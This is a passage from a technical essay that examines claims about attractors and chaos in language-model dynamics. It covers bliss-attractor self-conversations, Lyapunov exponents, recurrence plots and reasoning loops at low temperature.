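| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |

The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than the earlier one, probably because the summary counts only each conversation's main topic. According to *Overview*, part of the same summary, 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in loops about being unable to conclude. Conversations can end differently even for models from the same company, so "spiritual bliss" is a product of how particular models were trained and not a general property of language models that talk to themselves.

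Even for Opus 4, a steady bias could produce the same path without an attractor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations with repeated copying of images by AI, which tends to end in caricatures. Suppose that a number measures how spiritual a conversation is. If each turn closes a tenth of the distance to 1, a conversation that starts at 0 reaches 0.96 after 30 turns. If each turn simply adds 0.03, it reaches a similar value, 0.90. But two conversations that start 0.1 apart end only 0.004 apart under the first rule and still 0.1 apart under the second. Only the first rule would bring a conversation back after an interruption. Researchers could test for this by introducing an unrelated task after a conversation has reached the bliss state, then letting the two copies of the model continue freely.

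Thirty turns may also be too few to show where a conversation settles. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a conversation in which the user sent only "hi" each turn, which resembles holding a recurrent network's input constant. The model was confused for about seven turns, then told increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi". A 30-turn experiment would have ended during the storytelling and missed this final state.

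### What a Lyapunov exponent requires

Different starting points can converge on the same attractor, whereas in a chaotic system even nearly identical ones diverge. To look for chaos, Jaca and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, at temperature zero on slightly altered copies of the same prompt. They made the copies by adding a random perturbation, with a total length of about 0.0004, to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

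In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could even shrink. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped to its maximum within a few steps. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as strong sensitivity to initial conditions, but acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the usual measure of chaos, the *Lyapunov exponent*:

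$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{|\delta_0|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial difference between two states and $\delta_t$ is the difference after $t$ steps. A system is chaotic if $\lambda$ is positive and its motion stays bounded without settling into a repeating pattern. For example, the rule "double the number and drop the whole part" doubles a small difference at every step, so $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A difference of one millionth grows to span the whole range from 0 to 1 in about 20 steps.

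The order of the limits matters, because the difference has to be small enough to stay small throughout. In a standard transformer at temperature zero, a small enough difference changes no tokens, so it can spread to later tokens only through attention, which passes information upwards from one layer to the next. In a 28-layer model, it passes through at most 28 layers, however long the text becomes. Attention weights add up to 1 and layers normalise their inputs, so longer texts do not amplify the difference without limit. It therefore cannot grow exponentially with the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ over generation time is at most zero.

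The sudden divergence has a simpler explanation than exponential growth. A small difference can persist without growing until the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores, and then change which one is chosen. The expected time before divergence differs between the two processes. The table assumes $\lambda = 0.1$ for exponential growth. For near-ties, it assumes that the chance of a changed token at each step equals the size of the difference.

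| Initial difference | Exponential growth to size 1 | Average wait for a near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 0.001 | 69 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 0.0001 | 92 tokens | 10,000 tokens |

Jaca and colleagues propose using the time to the first different token in place of the exponent. Measuring it over several factors of ten would distinguish the two processes, but their stated range is only 0.00025 to 0.0005. Much smaller values are difficult to test because the model's 16-bit arithmetic rounds typical activations in steps of about 0.0005.

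They also limited attention to a window of recent tokens. The runs diverged almost at once with very short windows and later with long ones. At intermediate lengths they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed. This confirms that attention carries the difference forward, as it must in any transformer. It also suggests that at these intermediate lengths the difference died out without growing enough to change a token.

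A changed token can still redirect everything after it, much as a replaced sentence could change the final answer in the resampling experiments. Showing that small differences grow does not establish how often this happens. Jaca and colleagues' example prompts ask for essays, on interstellar propulsion and on childhood, where two runs can differ in wording without either being wrong. For reasoning, it would be more useful to measure how often the answer changes when one token is replaced with the second most likely one.

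Lyapunov exponents make more sense when the feedback is continuous. Farid describes work by Jones (2026), who fed a model the average embedding of its next-token predictions instead of the embedding of a single chosen token. This system could move between periodic orbits and chaos with positive finite-time exponents. Models that reason by feeding back hidden vectors have similar feedback, but ordinary text generation does not.

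### Recurrence plots, fractal dimension and stretching layers

Jaca and colleagues offer three further kinds of evidence for chaos. One is the *recurrence plot*, which marks every pair of times at which the states are close together. Diagonal lines appear when a stretch of the trajectory stays close to the path of an earlier stretch. In the last layer they found many short diagonals, which also appear in recurrence plots of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

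Repeated phrases also produce short diagonals. If a text uses the same five-word phrase twice, the states may be similar for about five steps and then separate. Jaca and colleagues attribute some of the regular patterns to lists and repeated templates. Farid found that the share of recurrences on diagonals in GPT-2 fell from 0.67 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.17 at 1.6, as the text became less repetitive. A simple control is to run a human-written essay through the model and plot the model's states. If the plot looks the same, the diagonals reflect the structure of the text rather than the dynamics of generating it.

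They also estimated the *correlation dimension*, which is the $D$ for which the share of pairs of states closer than $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^D$. A value that is not a whole number suggests a fractal. The last layer had a much lower dimension than random vectors. However, the calculation uses all pairs of states regardless of their order, so shuffling the tokens' hidden states would give the same value. Like PCA, it cannot provide evidence about a rule that takes one state to the next.

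Short runs limit the dimension too. To follow the scaling over a tenfold range of distances, at least one pair must remain at the smallest distance, which requires

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\,10^{-D} \ge 1$$

for $N$ states. Even a text that filled the 3,096-token context could not show a dimension above about 6.7 over that range, although the states have 1,536 coordinates. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.6, the scaling in the last layer broke down. They conclude that randomness suppresses the chaos, but greater repetition at temperature zero could also have produced the original pattern.

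The third kind of evidence comes from the Jacobians of each part of a layer. In every layer, attention and the feed-forward network could each stretch some small changes to the state. Normalisation removes the part of a change that points along the state and rescales the rest, while the residual connection carries the full change forward. Jaca and colleagues compare this with the stretching and folding that produce chaos.

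A stack of layers can shrink every change to its input even when each layer stretches some changes. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and quarters the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a stretching factor of 2, but together they halve every change. Farid found something similar in Pythia-70M. During training, individual layers stretched changes more and more, but the directions they stretched became less aligned, and the whole stack's stretching fell from 0.67 to 0.36 of the layers' combined stretching, measured on a logarithmic scale.

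In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, a finite change grew in the first few layers, levelled off and shrank in the last ones. Its size stayed proportional to the initial change. This shows how a single pass responds to a disturbance over depth time, but it cannot establish chaos over generation time.

### Repeated rethinking at low temperature

None of the chaos measures has yet predicted which reasoning traces will fail. The work on loops comes closer, because it suggests that long traces should get stuck in loops at low temperatures. Farid tested this by running Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on 18 school mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

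| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 56% | 61% | 22% | 22% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step with small changes of wording, and 13 of the 18 traces ran out of tokens. When it answered without a reasoning trace, it never looped, and it solved 42 to 48 per cent of a similar set of problems at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.0. The repeated rethinking appeared only in long traces, as we would expect if the model were getting trapped.

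The evidence is still thin. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The best temperature was also the one the model's developers already recommended, so the experiment did not predict a new setting. The escape law does not apply directly, because none of the traces repeated exactly, so there was no fixed sequence of tokens from which to calculate a gap.

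Researchers could still test a looser version of the law by running the same problem many times and counting how often the model rechecks its work. If the chance of another check stays at 80 per cent, about 11 per cent of traces will make at least ten checks. If rechecking, like a repetition loop, becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, the chance should rise with each check, and far more traces should run until the limit.
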